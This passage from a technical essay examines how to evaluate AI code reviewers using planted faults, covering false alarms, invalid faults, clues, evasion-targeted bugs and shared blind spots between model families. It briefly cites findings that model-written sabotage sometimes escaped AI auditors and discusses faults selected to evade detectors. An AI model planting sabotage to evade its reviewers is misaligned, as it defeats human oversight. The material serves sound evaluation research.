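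To measure false alarms, the evaluator also runs the detector on the original code, in a separate session with the same instructions. A report that appears for both versions cannot be about the planted fault, but it may still be correct, and evaluators differ in how they count such reports. Song counts every report that doesn't match the planted fault as a false alarm, which penalises a detector for being thorough. Pereira and colleagues put correct reports of other defects in a separate class called "valid suggestions", which also includes useful comments on style.

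The choice matters because a reviewer can make useful comments and still miss the known fault. Each of Pereira and colleagues' pull requests introduced one defect that developers later fixed. Another model had already removed the defects it judged impossible to infer from the code, but the best systems, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini revising their own reviews, still found only about a third of the rest. Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial reviewer, found 8.1%, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful.

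The safest way to settle an unmatched report is to reproduce the problem. If the problem is real, the evaluator can record it separately and exclude it from both the detection rate and the false-alarm count. Agreement between models is a poor substitute for reproduction. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 agents unanimously endorsing a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a cryptography library. The same paper shows why false alarms matter. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, stopped paying for vulnerability reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

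### Model-made bugs and mutants in the same designs

Mahmud's study comes closest to a matched comparison of how hard faults are to find, although it concerns hardware. Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog, in blocks called modules. RTLReviewBench has 114 pairs of modules, each with a specification, a correct version that passes a simulation test and a faulty version that fails it. In 97 of the pairs, a Qwen2.5-Coder model introduced the fault by accident while trying to write a working module. Engineers planted the faults in the other 17 by hand.

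In November 2026, Mahmud gave twelve models the specification and one version of the module at a time, and asked whether that version was correct. Of the designs, 42 also had a mutant made by rule from the correct version. The last two columns of the table show the number of misses on these 42 designs.

| Model | Faulty modules missed (of 114) | Correct modules rejected (of 114) | Model-made bugs missed (of 42) | Mutants missed (of 42) |
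|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, extended thinking | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 11.4% | 2 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.8% | 14.9% | 2 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2.6% | 15.8% | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 3 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% | 38.6% | 2 | 0 |
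| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% | 53.5% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 9 | 4 |
| All twelve | 4.3% | 23.8% | 28 of 504 | 9 of 504 |

Most of the models' errors were false alarms. They rejected correct modules 325 times and missed faulty ones 59 times. Often the model had misapplied a rule of the language or invented a requirement, for example about timing. All twelve models rejected one supposedly correct module, with good reason, since it contradicts a diagram in its own specification.

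On the 42 shared designs, the models missed 5.6% of the model-made bugs and 1.8% of the mutants. They rejected the correct versions at almost the same rate in both conditions, 22% and 21%, so a change in how readily they flagged code does not explain the difference. Llama, the weakest model, does not explain it either, because the other models missed 19 model-made bugs and 5 mutants, each out of 462. Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible token, while a model's accidental bug sits in code the model wrote to look right.

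Mahmud reports a *p*-value below 0.001, but this overstates the evidence because the test treats the 504 pairs of verdicts as independent when they concern only 42 designs. If the correlation between the twelve pairs on one design were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3, and the 504 pairs would carry about as much information as 117 independent ones. The gap would then be suggestive at best. No single model showed a significant difference in accuracy between the two kinds of bug after correction for multiple tests.

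The result also doesn't show whether models can plant stealthy faults on purpose, because it compares accidental model-made bugs with edits made by rule. The modules are at most 134 lines long, and none of the faults spans several files. The models reviewing them had a full specification and only had to choose a verdict, while Pereira and colleagues' reviewers had to decide what in a whole pull request deserved a comment. That probably explains much of why the models found 96% of the faults and Pereira and colleagues' reviewers found a third.

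RTLReviewBench cannot show whether people or models write stealthier faults, because most of its hand-planted bugs are in longer modules. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2026 that model-written sabotage was weaker than human-written sabotage but sometimes escaped auditors of similar capability.

### Faults that only look stealthy

RTLReviewBench originally had 120 pairs, including ten bugs from a fine-tuned generator. Three of the ten were not logic errors. Each of those modules had the same logic as the correct version plus an explicit time delay, which made its output arrive too late for the simulator's test. Most of the models missed 30% to 50% of the ten, which seemed to show a serious blind spot, but a reviewer who rightly approved the three delayed modules would already have an apparent miss rate of 30%. After Mahmud removed those three, nine of the twelve models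 missed none of the other seven.

The audit found three more modules that failed only because of how the simulator handles the start of a run. The six invalid modules made up 5% of the designs but accounted for 59 of the 118 recorded misses. Removing them cut the overall miss rate from 8.2% to 4.3%.

An invalid fault looks hard to find because a good detector doesn't report it, and so does a flaw that no input can trigger. Suppose someone changes postage.py so that it charges the wrong price for parcels over 100 kg, but the checkout page refuses anything over 30 kg. A reviewer who knows about the limit may reasonably not report the change, and the scorer would record a miss. Requiring a working trigger for each fault prevents this error. Running the trigger through the program's normal entry point also prevents a subtler version, in which the test calls a function in a way that the program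 never does.

Technical failures can also make faults look harder to find than they are. Song audited the session records and found that 14 reviews had crashed, timed out or produced unreadable output, but the original scoring had treated them as reviews that found nothing. Eight of the 14 came from one condition, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the work without seeing the original request. Song excluded all 14. Such failures are not evidence that the faults were subtle, though a team choosing a reviewer might prefer to count them, since a crashed review finds no bugs.

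### Clues that give a fault away

Other errors make faults look easier to find than they are. When Yang and colleagues built SWE-smith, their model tended to add comments pointing out the bugs it had inserted, so they had to forbid this explicitly. Mahmud dropped eight items from one source because the specification or a comment revealed the answer. Strange names can also reveal a fault, as the word "flag" did in some of the AI Cyber Challenge's backdoors.

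Wei and colleagues delete the repository's history, which stops a detector from looking up the original code, but the detector may still have memorized that code in training. Most of the correct modules in RTLReviewBench come from a public benchmark, and Mahmud warns that they may be in the models' training data. A model that has memorized the correct version could detect a change without identifying why it matters.

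Some clues are harder to list, because a generator's style may differ from the rest of the project's. An evaluator can test for them by having the generator also make harmless rewrites of similar amounts of code in similar places, using tests to check that the program's behaviour stays the same. The detector then reviews these rewrites along with the faults. If the detector flags 60% of the faults and 50% of the rewrites, much of its success probably comes from recognising the generator's style. If it flags only 5% of the rewrites, style is a less likely explanation.

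Evaluators should remove only the clues that exist because someone planted the fault, and leave those that also occur in ordinary code. Developers leave outdated comments, for example, and a reviewer who notices that a comment gives the unit as kilograms while the code returns grams is reviewing well.

### Bugs made to get past a detector

BUGFARM, a generator from Ibrahimzada and colleagues, was an early attempt to make bugs that learned detectors would miss. It has GPT-3.5-turbo change only the statements that matter least to how a particular code model represents a Java method. The researchers targeted CodeBERT, CodeT5 and NatGen, three small models they had trained to label a single method as buggy or correct. They compared BUGFARM with Khanfir and colleagues' mutation tool, μBERT, and with LEAM, which learned to make bugs from real fixes.

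The table gives miss rates for detectors trained on real bugs. The last column, which is calculated from the paper's precision and detection rates rather than reported there, is almost the same for all three sources of bugs.

| Detector | BUGFARM bugs missed | μBERT bugs missed | LEAM bugs missed | Correct methods flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 68% | 64% | 59% | 26% |
| CodeT5 | 55% | 51% | 46% | 46% |
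| NatGen | 39% | 39% | 33% | 60% |

BUGFARM's bugs were slightly harder to detect than the other tools' bugs. The gap was sometimes larger when the detectors were trained on synthetic bugs. For example, CodeBERT trained on LEAM's bugs missed 59% of BUGFARM's bugs and 42% of μBERT's.

CodeT5 flagged 45% of the BUGFARM bugs and about 47% of the correct methods, so it could not tell them apart, and its 55% miss rate is not evidence that the bugs are subtle. NatGen missed far fewer bugs than CodeBERT mainly because it flagged more than twice as much correct code. These results therefore give little idea of how often a current reviewer would miss BUGFARM's bugs. Ibrahimzada and colleagues do not claim that the bugs resemble real ones.

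Keeping only the faults that a strong detector misses makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of harmless changes wrongly labelled as faults. Suppose a generator plants 1,000 changes, of which 900 are real faults and 100 are harmless. The detector misses 5% of the faults and rightly passes 95% of the harmless changes. Keeping only the changes it passed leaves 45 faults and 95 harmless changes, so the share of wrong labels rises from 10% to 68%.

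The 45 real faults may not be especially hard to find either. If every fault had the same 5% chance of going undetected, these 45 would have been missed by chance, and the same detector would find about 43 of them on a second run. Its score on them from the original results would still be zero, which is an extreme form of the bias that comes from selecting bugs by solve rate.

Mahmud's "Hard" split, a milder case, contains the 22 pairs in which at least six of the twelve models misjudged one of the two modules. The models' average accuracy falls from 86% on the full set to 67% on this split, but Mahmud warns that the split is a target for future models and not a fair estimate for the twelve used to select it. Its difficulty also has little to do with stealth, since the models missed an average of 12% of its faulty modules but rejected 55% of the correct ones.

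An evaluator who wants harder faults should confirm that each fault is valid before filtering for difficulty, then use one group of detectors to select the faults and test a different group on them. Keeping some of the easy faults also helps. Suppose the selecting detector misses 50 of 1,000 valid faults. The evaluator keeps those 50 and a random 95 of the other 950, and gives each of the 95 a weight of ten. If a new detector finds 20 of the 50 and 90 of the 95, its estimated detection rate on the original set is (20 + 900) / 1,000 = 92%. Without the weights, its score would be 110 / 145 = 76%, which depends mostly on how many easy faults the evaluator kept.

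## Why a similar generator and detector may share blind spots

The same faults can be easy for one detector and hard for another, so it may matter which model planted them. Shared blind spots are the greatest concern when the generator and the detector belong to the same family, meaning they share a developer or much of their training. In Pushkar and colleagues' study, for example, the model that planted the weaknesses was also one of the five detectors.

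The argument for a biased test has three premises:

1. Similar models have similar ideas of what can go wrong in a program.
2. A generator plants only the kinds of fault it can conceive.
3. A detector overlooks the kinds of fault it cannot conceive.

If all three are true, the test leaves out exactly the faults that the detector would miss. A shared blind spot is a class of faults that the generator tends not to plant and the detector tends not to find. Suppose neither model accounts for a customer changing the delivery address after postage.py has calculated the price. The generator then plants no faults of this kind. Even if the detector finds 90% of the planted faults, it would probably miss a real fault of this kind.

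### Separate authors, common mistakes

The classic evidence that separate authors make the same mistakes comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a system takes the majority answer. This works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether the failures are independent.

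Students wrote 27 Pascal programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out faults the programs had in common. All 27 then ran on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from those of a 28th "gold" program.

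The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If program *i* fails on a share *pᵢ* of inputs and the failures are independent, the chance that more than one program fails on a given input is

1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, where *P*₀ = Π(1 − *pᵢ*) and *P*₁ = *P*₀ Σ *pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*).

*P*₀ is the chance that no program fails, and *P*₁ is the chance that exactly one does. With the published failure rates, the formula predicts about 126 joint failures in a million inputs, a tenth of the number observed.

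About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Alternatively, compilers and tests may catch unusual mistakes and leave common ones.

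The result concerns one small program, and some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, which prompted *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. However, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and counted 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

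The 1986 experiment supports the idea that separate authors share blind spots, but it also weakens the case that similarity causes them. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so much of the overlap probably came from the problem itself. If hard problems mislead every model, choosing a detector from another family will help only a little. Similarity matters only if related models share more mistakes than unrelated ones. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that programs by the same model failed together more often than programs by different models, though both kinds failed together more often than expected by chance.

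### Planting a fault is easier than finding one

A model can plant faults that it would later miss as a detector, which weakens the claim that a generator plants only what it can conceive. The generator starts with working code and chooses what to break. It can delete a check on the length of an input without working out which input would then cause trouble, while a detector has to notice that something is missing from thousands of lines.

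In Song's experiment, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 planted all 150 errors, according to his records, yet a fresh review by the same model found only 27% of them on average. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Song's program searched the reviews for keywords from Korean descriptions of the errors, and in one round 20 of the 30 reviews by Opus 4.6 were in English.

Tools and instructions can also widen the range of faults a generator produces. An evaluator can assign fault types from a catalogue, have the model undo old bug fixes, or make some edits using fixed rules. The model also doesn't have to think of the faults it introduces by accident while trying to write working code.

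A weaker version of the premise is still plausible. Without such help, a generator will plant some kinds of fault much more often than others, and validation can narrow the range further. For example, CyberForge's agentic pipeline keeps only the weaknesses that its model can trigger, and those may also be easier for a similar detector to find.

### Finding a fault that nobody expected

A detector can find a fault it didn't have in mind beforehand by running the program, following a value from one file to another, or noticing that a comment contradicts the code. A reviewer who had never thought about units could still find the postage fault by seeing a price of £6,000. Detectors also overlook many faults they could easily describe, because they don't examine the right line closely enough.

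Even so, some evidence suggests that models are worse at noticing errors like their own. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had language models judge answers to problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured how similar two models' answers were by converting the text into numerical vectors and comparing them. The more similar the answers, the more often one model accepted the other's wrong answers, both within and between model families.

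One possible reason is that many recent models check their work before answering. Lu and colleagues found wording that suggested self-checking in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models. A wrong answer may already have survived one check by the model that wrote it, so a second check by the same model is less likely to catch it.

These were unintentional mistakes in answers, not faults planted in code, so the result is most relevant to accidental faults, such as those from FeatAdd. It also suggests the opposite of the original argument, because a similar detector would miss more of the faults in the test and its detection rate would be too low.

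### Why the bias can go either way

Suppose 60% of real faults are easy for a certain detector, which finds 90% of them, and 40% are hard, of which it finds 30%. Its true detection rate is

0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 30% = 66%.

Consider a detector that finds 90% of easy faults and 30% of hard ones. If a generator with similar blind spots plants 90% easy faults and 10% hard ones, the measured detection rate is 84%. If the evaluator instead selects faults that tend to evade this detector, and 80% of the resulting set is hard, the same detector's measured rate is 42%. When *e* is the share of easy faults, the measured rate is 30% + 60% × *e*, so each ten-point error in that share changes the measured rate by six points.

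The bias can also change which detector seems better. A second detector in the table, from another family, finds 80% of the same easy faults and 50% of the hard ones.

| Set of faults | Easy share | Detector 1 | Detector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real faults | 60% | 66% | 68% |
| Generator with detector 1's blind spots | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Faults selected to evade detector 1 | 20% | 42% | 56% |

The second detector is slightly better on real faults, but the first detector does better on faults from the first generator. Selecting faults that evade the first detector exaggerates the second detector's lead.

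The more likely bias depends on how the evaluator made the set. A set made with a plain request for bugs, or with a reward like SSR's that penalises bugs the model can never repair, probably omits some of the generator's blind spots. A set of accidental faults, or of faults chosen because a similar model missed them, probably overrepresents those blind spots. The biases could nearly cancel in a set that combines these methods, but only by luck.

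### Recognising a family's style

A detector might also do well on its own family's faults because it recognises the family's style. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in translation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts for translation tests, with instructions to vary the topic, length and style. Each model's texts still resembled each other more than they resembled another model's, even when the topics differed.

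The models also did better on their own tests. When an independent program scored the translations, each of the three models ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the test also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places. An evaluator should therefore avoid using a model from the generator's family to decide which reports count as finds. Most of these tests used languages with little training text, such as Bemba and Aymara, where the models wrote more repetitively, so the effect may be smaller in common programming languages.

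In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes of a model's advantage on tests it wrote itself. Seven models each wrote tests in mathematics and language understanding, and all seven took every test. The researchers divided each model's score by the average score and compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a human-written test. A model with an average score on the human-written test for a subject would typically score about 10% above average on its own test in mathematics and about 6% above average in language understanding.

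Wrong answer keys accounted for most of the effect, because a model that wrote a wrong key often made the same error when it took the test. Yuan and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect in mathematics to wrong keys, 18% to the choice of questions and 15% to style. These shares are rough, since the three effects add up to more than the total and some measurements used another model in place of human experts. They are still encouraging for fault seeding, because an oracle that runs the code can remove most of the equivalent errors, which are harmless changes that the generator records as faults and a similar detector also reports.

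A detector could also be less likely to flag code in a familiar style, because language models tend to rate their own writing favourably. An evaluator can separate these effects from real detection by comparing how often the detector flags harmless rewrites by models from its own family and from another family.

### Crossing generators with detectors

An evaluator can test for all of these effects together by having several generators plant faults and giving every set to every detector. Here is a hypothetical result with two families:

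| | Generator 1's faults | Generator 2's faults |
|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 60% | 80% |
| Detector 2 | 75% | 70% |

Same-family pairs average (60 + 70) / 2 = 65%, while cross-family pairs average (80 + 75) / 2 = 77.5%. This is a statistical interaction, meaning that a detector's result depends on which generator produced the faults. Each detector does worse on its own family's faults, as expected if the faults were accidental. If generators left out their own family's blind spots, same-family pairs would score higher.

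Results from generator 1 alone would not show a shared blind spot, because detector 1, which trails by 15 points on those faults, might simply be the weaker detector. In the full design, each detector and each generator appears once in the same-family average and once in the cross-family average, so a weak detector or a generator with unusually hard faults lowers both averages equally. For example, if detector 1 found 50% of generator 1's faults and 60% of generator 2's, and detector 2 found 70% and 80%, both averages would be 65% despite the 20-point gap between the detectors.

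Song used only one generator, and he acknowledges that his experiment cannot separate a reviewer's independence from its ability. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of how well models check mathematical solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions. Gemini's result alone would look like a blind spot, but GPT-5's result suggests that those errors may have been hard to find.

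Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, studied accidental mistakes in 116 programming tasks using all four writer-reviewer pairings of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. One model wrote each program, then the same model or the other one reviewed it and returned a final version without running the code. GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's Codex.

| Writer | Reviewer | Wrong programs fixed | Working programs broken | Final pass rate |
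|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |

The results mostly show that Claude was the better reviewer. Programs it reviewed passed 90.5% of the time, compared with 83.6% for GPT-5.5, and much of GPT-5.5's deficit came from breaking programs that already worked. Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs better than GPT-5.5 did, which on its own seems to support the idea of shared blind spots. But GPT-5.5 did worse than Claude on Claude's programs, and the averages for same-model and cross-model pairs were nearly equal, at 87.9% and 86.2%.

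The number of wrong programs fixed is closer to a detection rate, although a reviewer may notice a fault and fail to fix it. Cross-model pairs did slightly better on this measure, but the difference comes entirely from five programs, and both reviewers fixed the same number of Claude's wrong programs. The experiment therefore neither establishes nor rules out a modest shared blind spot.

A crossed design needs many faults to detect a moderate effect. In the hypothetical example, with 100 faults from each generator, the 95% interval for the 12.5-point gap is about 4 to 21 points if the four rates are independent. With 50 faults from each, it is about 0 to 25 points. Both detectors review the same faults, so a paired analysis would usually narrow these intervals, but closely related faults would widen them.

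Very high detection rates can also create a false interaction between generator and detector. Suppose detector 1 finds 95% of generator 1's faults and 98% of generator 2's, while detector 2 finds 50% and 70%. Same-family pairs average 82.5% and cross-family pairs 74%, an apparent gap of 8.5 points. But generator 2's faults are easier for both detectors, and detector 1 has little room to improve on them. The odds of finding a fault (finds divided by misses) are about 2.6 times as high on generator 2's faults as on generator 1's for detector 1, and 2.3 times as high for detector 2. The interaction almost disappears on this scale, so evaluators should check results near 0% or 100% using odds as well as percentages.

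Two families are too few to show that shared lineage is the cause. Detector 1 might do better on generator 2's faults because it is good at memory errors and generator 2 happens to plant many of them. With four or five families and at least two models from each, the evaluator could check whether the pattern follows family membership. Even then, an average difference of zero between same-family and cross-family detection rates could hide two opposite effects. Generators might plant fewer of the faults that their family tends to miss, while detectors from that family miss more of the faults that remain.

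### Faults that every model leaves out

A crossed design can reveal a fault that every detector misses, as long as some generator planted it. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes vulnerability samples that defeated every model tested. But the results do not measure how well detectors find a kind of fault that no generator plants, however many models the evaluator adds.

Suppose the kind of fault missing from the planted set makes up 15% of real faults, and a detector finds 80% of the rest. Its true detection rate could be anywhere from 68%, if it finds none of the missing kind, to 83%, if it finds all of that kind. Reweighting the planted faults cannot narrow this range, because the set contains no examples of the missing kind. The evaluator would also need a sample of real faults to know the 15% figure.

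Knight and Leveson's experiment had the same limitation, because it could not detect a mistake common to all 27 programs and the gold program. They thought such a mistake very unlikely and pointed out that it would only strengthen their conclusion, since the programs would have even more faults in common. In a test of code review, a blind spot shared by the generator and detector could instead make the detector look better than it is.

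The remedy is to add columns to the table for real faults or faults seeded by people, although people have blind spots too. A modest sample can reveal a large bias. If a detector finds 84% of the planted faults but only 66 of 100 real ones, the 95% interval for the real faults is about 56% to 75%, so the planted set is clearly too easy. The real faults should preferably be unpublished, because Yuan and colleagues found that some models had already seen the human-written tests, which raised their scores on those tests and made the model-written tests look unfairly hard for them.

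## How far models' mistakes overlap in practice

Testing a model on bugs written by another model from the same family distorts the results only if related models' mistakes overlap more than unrelated models' do. Researchers have measured this overlap most thoroughly on multiple-choice questions, where a program can compare thousands of answers from hundreds of models. The evidence on code is newer and more limited, and most of it concerns accidental mistakes.

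### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured how much more often two models agree than independent models of the same accuracy would. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), is

*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

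Here *c*_obs is the chance that the two models choose the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options, averaged over all questions. The other term, *c*_exp, is the same chance for independent models. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂, and every question has *k* options, then

*c*_exp = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) / (*k* − 1)

The first part of *c*_exp is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A *κ* of 0 means the models agree as often as independent ones would, and 1 means they always agree. For two models that are each right on 70% of four-option questions, *c*_exp is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52. If they agree on 70% of the questions, *κ* is 0.18 / 0.48, or about 0.38. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on about 88% to get the same *κ*.

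A positive score doesn't prove that two models reason similarly, because the baseline treats every question as equally hard. Suppose two models take a test with four options per question. Both always answer the same half correctly, and on the rest each has a 40% chance of being right and independently picks a wrong option at random otherwise. Each model is right 70% of the time, but they give the same answer on 64% of the questions, compared with the baseline's 52%, so *κ* is 0.25. Comparing scores across pairs of models is therefore more informative than looking at the score for a single pair.

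Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself. After the researchers controlled for the answering models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

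When one model scores another's code review comments, choosing a judge from a different model family removes only the most obvious favouritism. The judge may still make many of the same mistakes as the reviewer, even if different developers built the two models.

That risk may also grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend.

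### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. On Helm, a public leaderboard with data for 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. On a larger HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random guessing is a weak baseline because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. An error in the answer key would also raise agreement, because good models would choose the true answer and all be marked wrong.

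Sharing a developer raised two models' agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points on the HuggingFace leaderboard and 2.2 points on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added another 7.6 points on HuggingFace, but Helm had no consistent data on architecture. According to the published regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree about 13.5 points more often on Helm than two average ones, roughly six times the effect of sharing a developer. The same difference in accuracy would add only about 5 points on HuggingFace.

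Models from different developers may also be closely related. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. An evaluator who picks a detector from another company may therefore still get one that is closely related to the generator.

Both papers use models from 2025 or earlier and mostly test multiple-choice answers, although Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when models rated job applicants. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares more recent language models with two classifiers that return only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts, though it doesn't test code either. On one classifier's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared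 with 50% if errors were independent. Some of these verdicts may count as errors only because nobody had explained the rating conventions to the judges, but changing the type of model did little to avoid them.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Two studies from 2026 test for the same overlap in code. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. If two programs fail *Fᵢ* and *Fⱼ* of *T* tests independently, they should share *FᵢFⱼ*/*T* failures on average. The researchers divided the number of shared failures above this average by its standard deviation under independence, and the average score was 2.04. At that score, two programs that each fail 4 of 10 tests would share about 3.2 failures instead of the expected 1.6.

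Pairs of programs from the same model scored 0.36 higher than pairs from different models, and the gap grew to 0.78 on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum size. Changing the prompt style made almost no difference. When three programs voted on each answer, groups from a single model achieved 27% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, while mixed groups achieved 44%.

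Unlike Goel and colleagues, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models resembled other models less. The two results may be compatible, because Goel and colleagues compared each model with others of similar accuracy, while Nogueira and colleagues compared strong models with a group that included many much weaker ones. Most of the twelve models were also small or fairly old, so the results don't show whether today's strongest models are converging on the same coding mistakes.

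In Ron and colleagues' repeat of the Knight and Leveson experiment, the shared mistakes mostly came from the problem being solved. Of the 48 programs, 21 failed at least once. Among these 21, 65% of pairs written with the same coding agent failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 55% of pairs written with different agents. The main cause was a mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. The agents came from several developers, and switching agents would often not have avoided this mistake.

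### A reviewer from the writer's own developer

Even when two models' programs fail together, one model might still catch the other's mistake in a review. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested this more directly by having models review code written by Claude Haiku 4.5. The first set contained short Python functions, of which 110 passed the tests Haiku had seen but failed hidden ones, and 150 passed both. Each reviewer read every function eight times, and a function counted as flagged if the reviewer flagged it at least once.

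One reviewer was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and the other was a stronger model from the writer's developer, Anthropic. Dong also tested code for scientific problems, where the Anthropic reviewer was Claude Haiku 4.5 itself. The 3.6% and 25.9% figures in the table come from subtracting the reported differences.

| Code and rule for flagging | Anthropic reviewer: faulty code flagged | Anthropic reviewer: correct code flagged | GPT-5.6 Terra: faulty code flagged | GPT-5.6 Terra: correct code flagged |
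|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions, serious findings only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Short functions, any finding | 59.1% | 34.0% | 34.5% | 19.3% |
| Scientific code, serious findings only | 25.9% | 18.0% | 72.8% | 36.0% |

In the first row, the Anthropic reviewer flagged faulty functions barely more often than correct ones. This may not be a severe blind spot, because the reviewer graded most of the problems it reported as too minor to block the code. When Dong counted minor findings too, it flagged more of the faulty functions than Terra did. Some of those reports may have been unrelated to the actual fault, since the reviewer also reported problems in a third of the correct functions.

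The scientific code provides better evidence of a blind spot. Terra flagged twice as much correct code as Haiku but nearly three times as much faulty code, so a greater readiness to flag does not fully explain its lead. However, Haiku is Anthropic's smaller and cheaper line of models, and Terra may be better at science. Dong also set the Anthropic models' randomness to zero, which makes eight readings less varied, but left Terra's at its default.

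### Why strength and lineage are hard to separate

The same problem affects Xiang and colleagues' comparison of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 wrong programs, and GPT-5.5 itself fixed 21 of them.

The study used only two models, so switching to a reviewer from a different lineage also changed the reviewer's ability. Claude's advantage on these programs could therefore come from being unrelated to GPT-5.5, from being the better reviewer, or from both. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate these two explanations.

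Fixing a program is also weak evidence that the reviewer found its fault. Claude's own programs failed only 10 of the 116 tasks, so they passed at least 23 of the 33 tasks that GPT-5.5's programs failed. On those tasks, Claude could have fixed GPT-5.5's program by solving the problem again, without noticing what GPT-5.5 had done wrong. The instructions made this easy because the reviewer always had to return a complete program. In one of the 26 fixes, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the scoring program from reading the answer.

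Having to return a program may also explain some of the damage. In one example, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method for calculating medians with a faulty one. A reviewer who only had to report problems might have raised a false alarm but would not have broken the program.

Comparing reviewers of equal strength would help separate the two explanations. If an OpenAI model reviewed other developers' code as well as Claude does but still missed more of GPT-5.5's faults than Claude did, lineage would be the better explanation. The same ambiguity applies to Redwood Research's finding that auditors sometimes missed sabotage written by models of similar capability, since that sabotage may have been hard for any auditor to find.

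### Reviews of planted errors

Song's experiment is closer to fault seeding because Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors deliberately. The experiment used ten Python modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained one error of each of five types, including factual mistakes, contradictions and missing functions.

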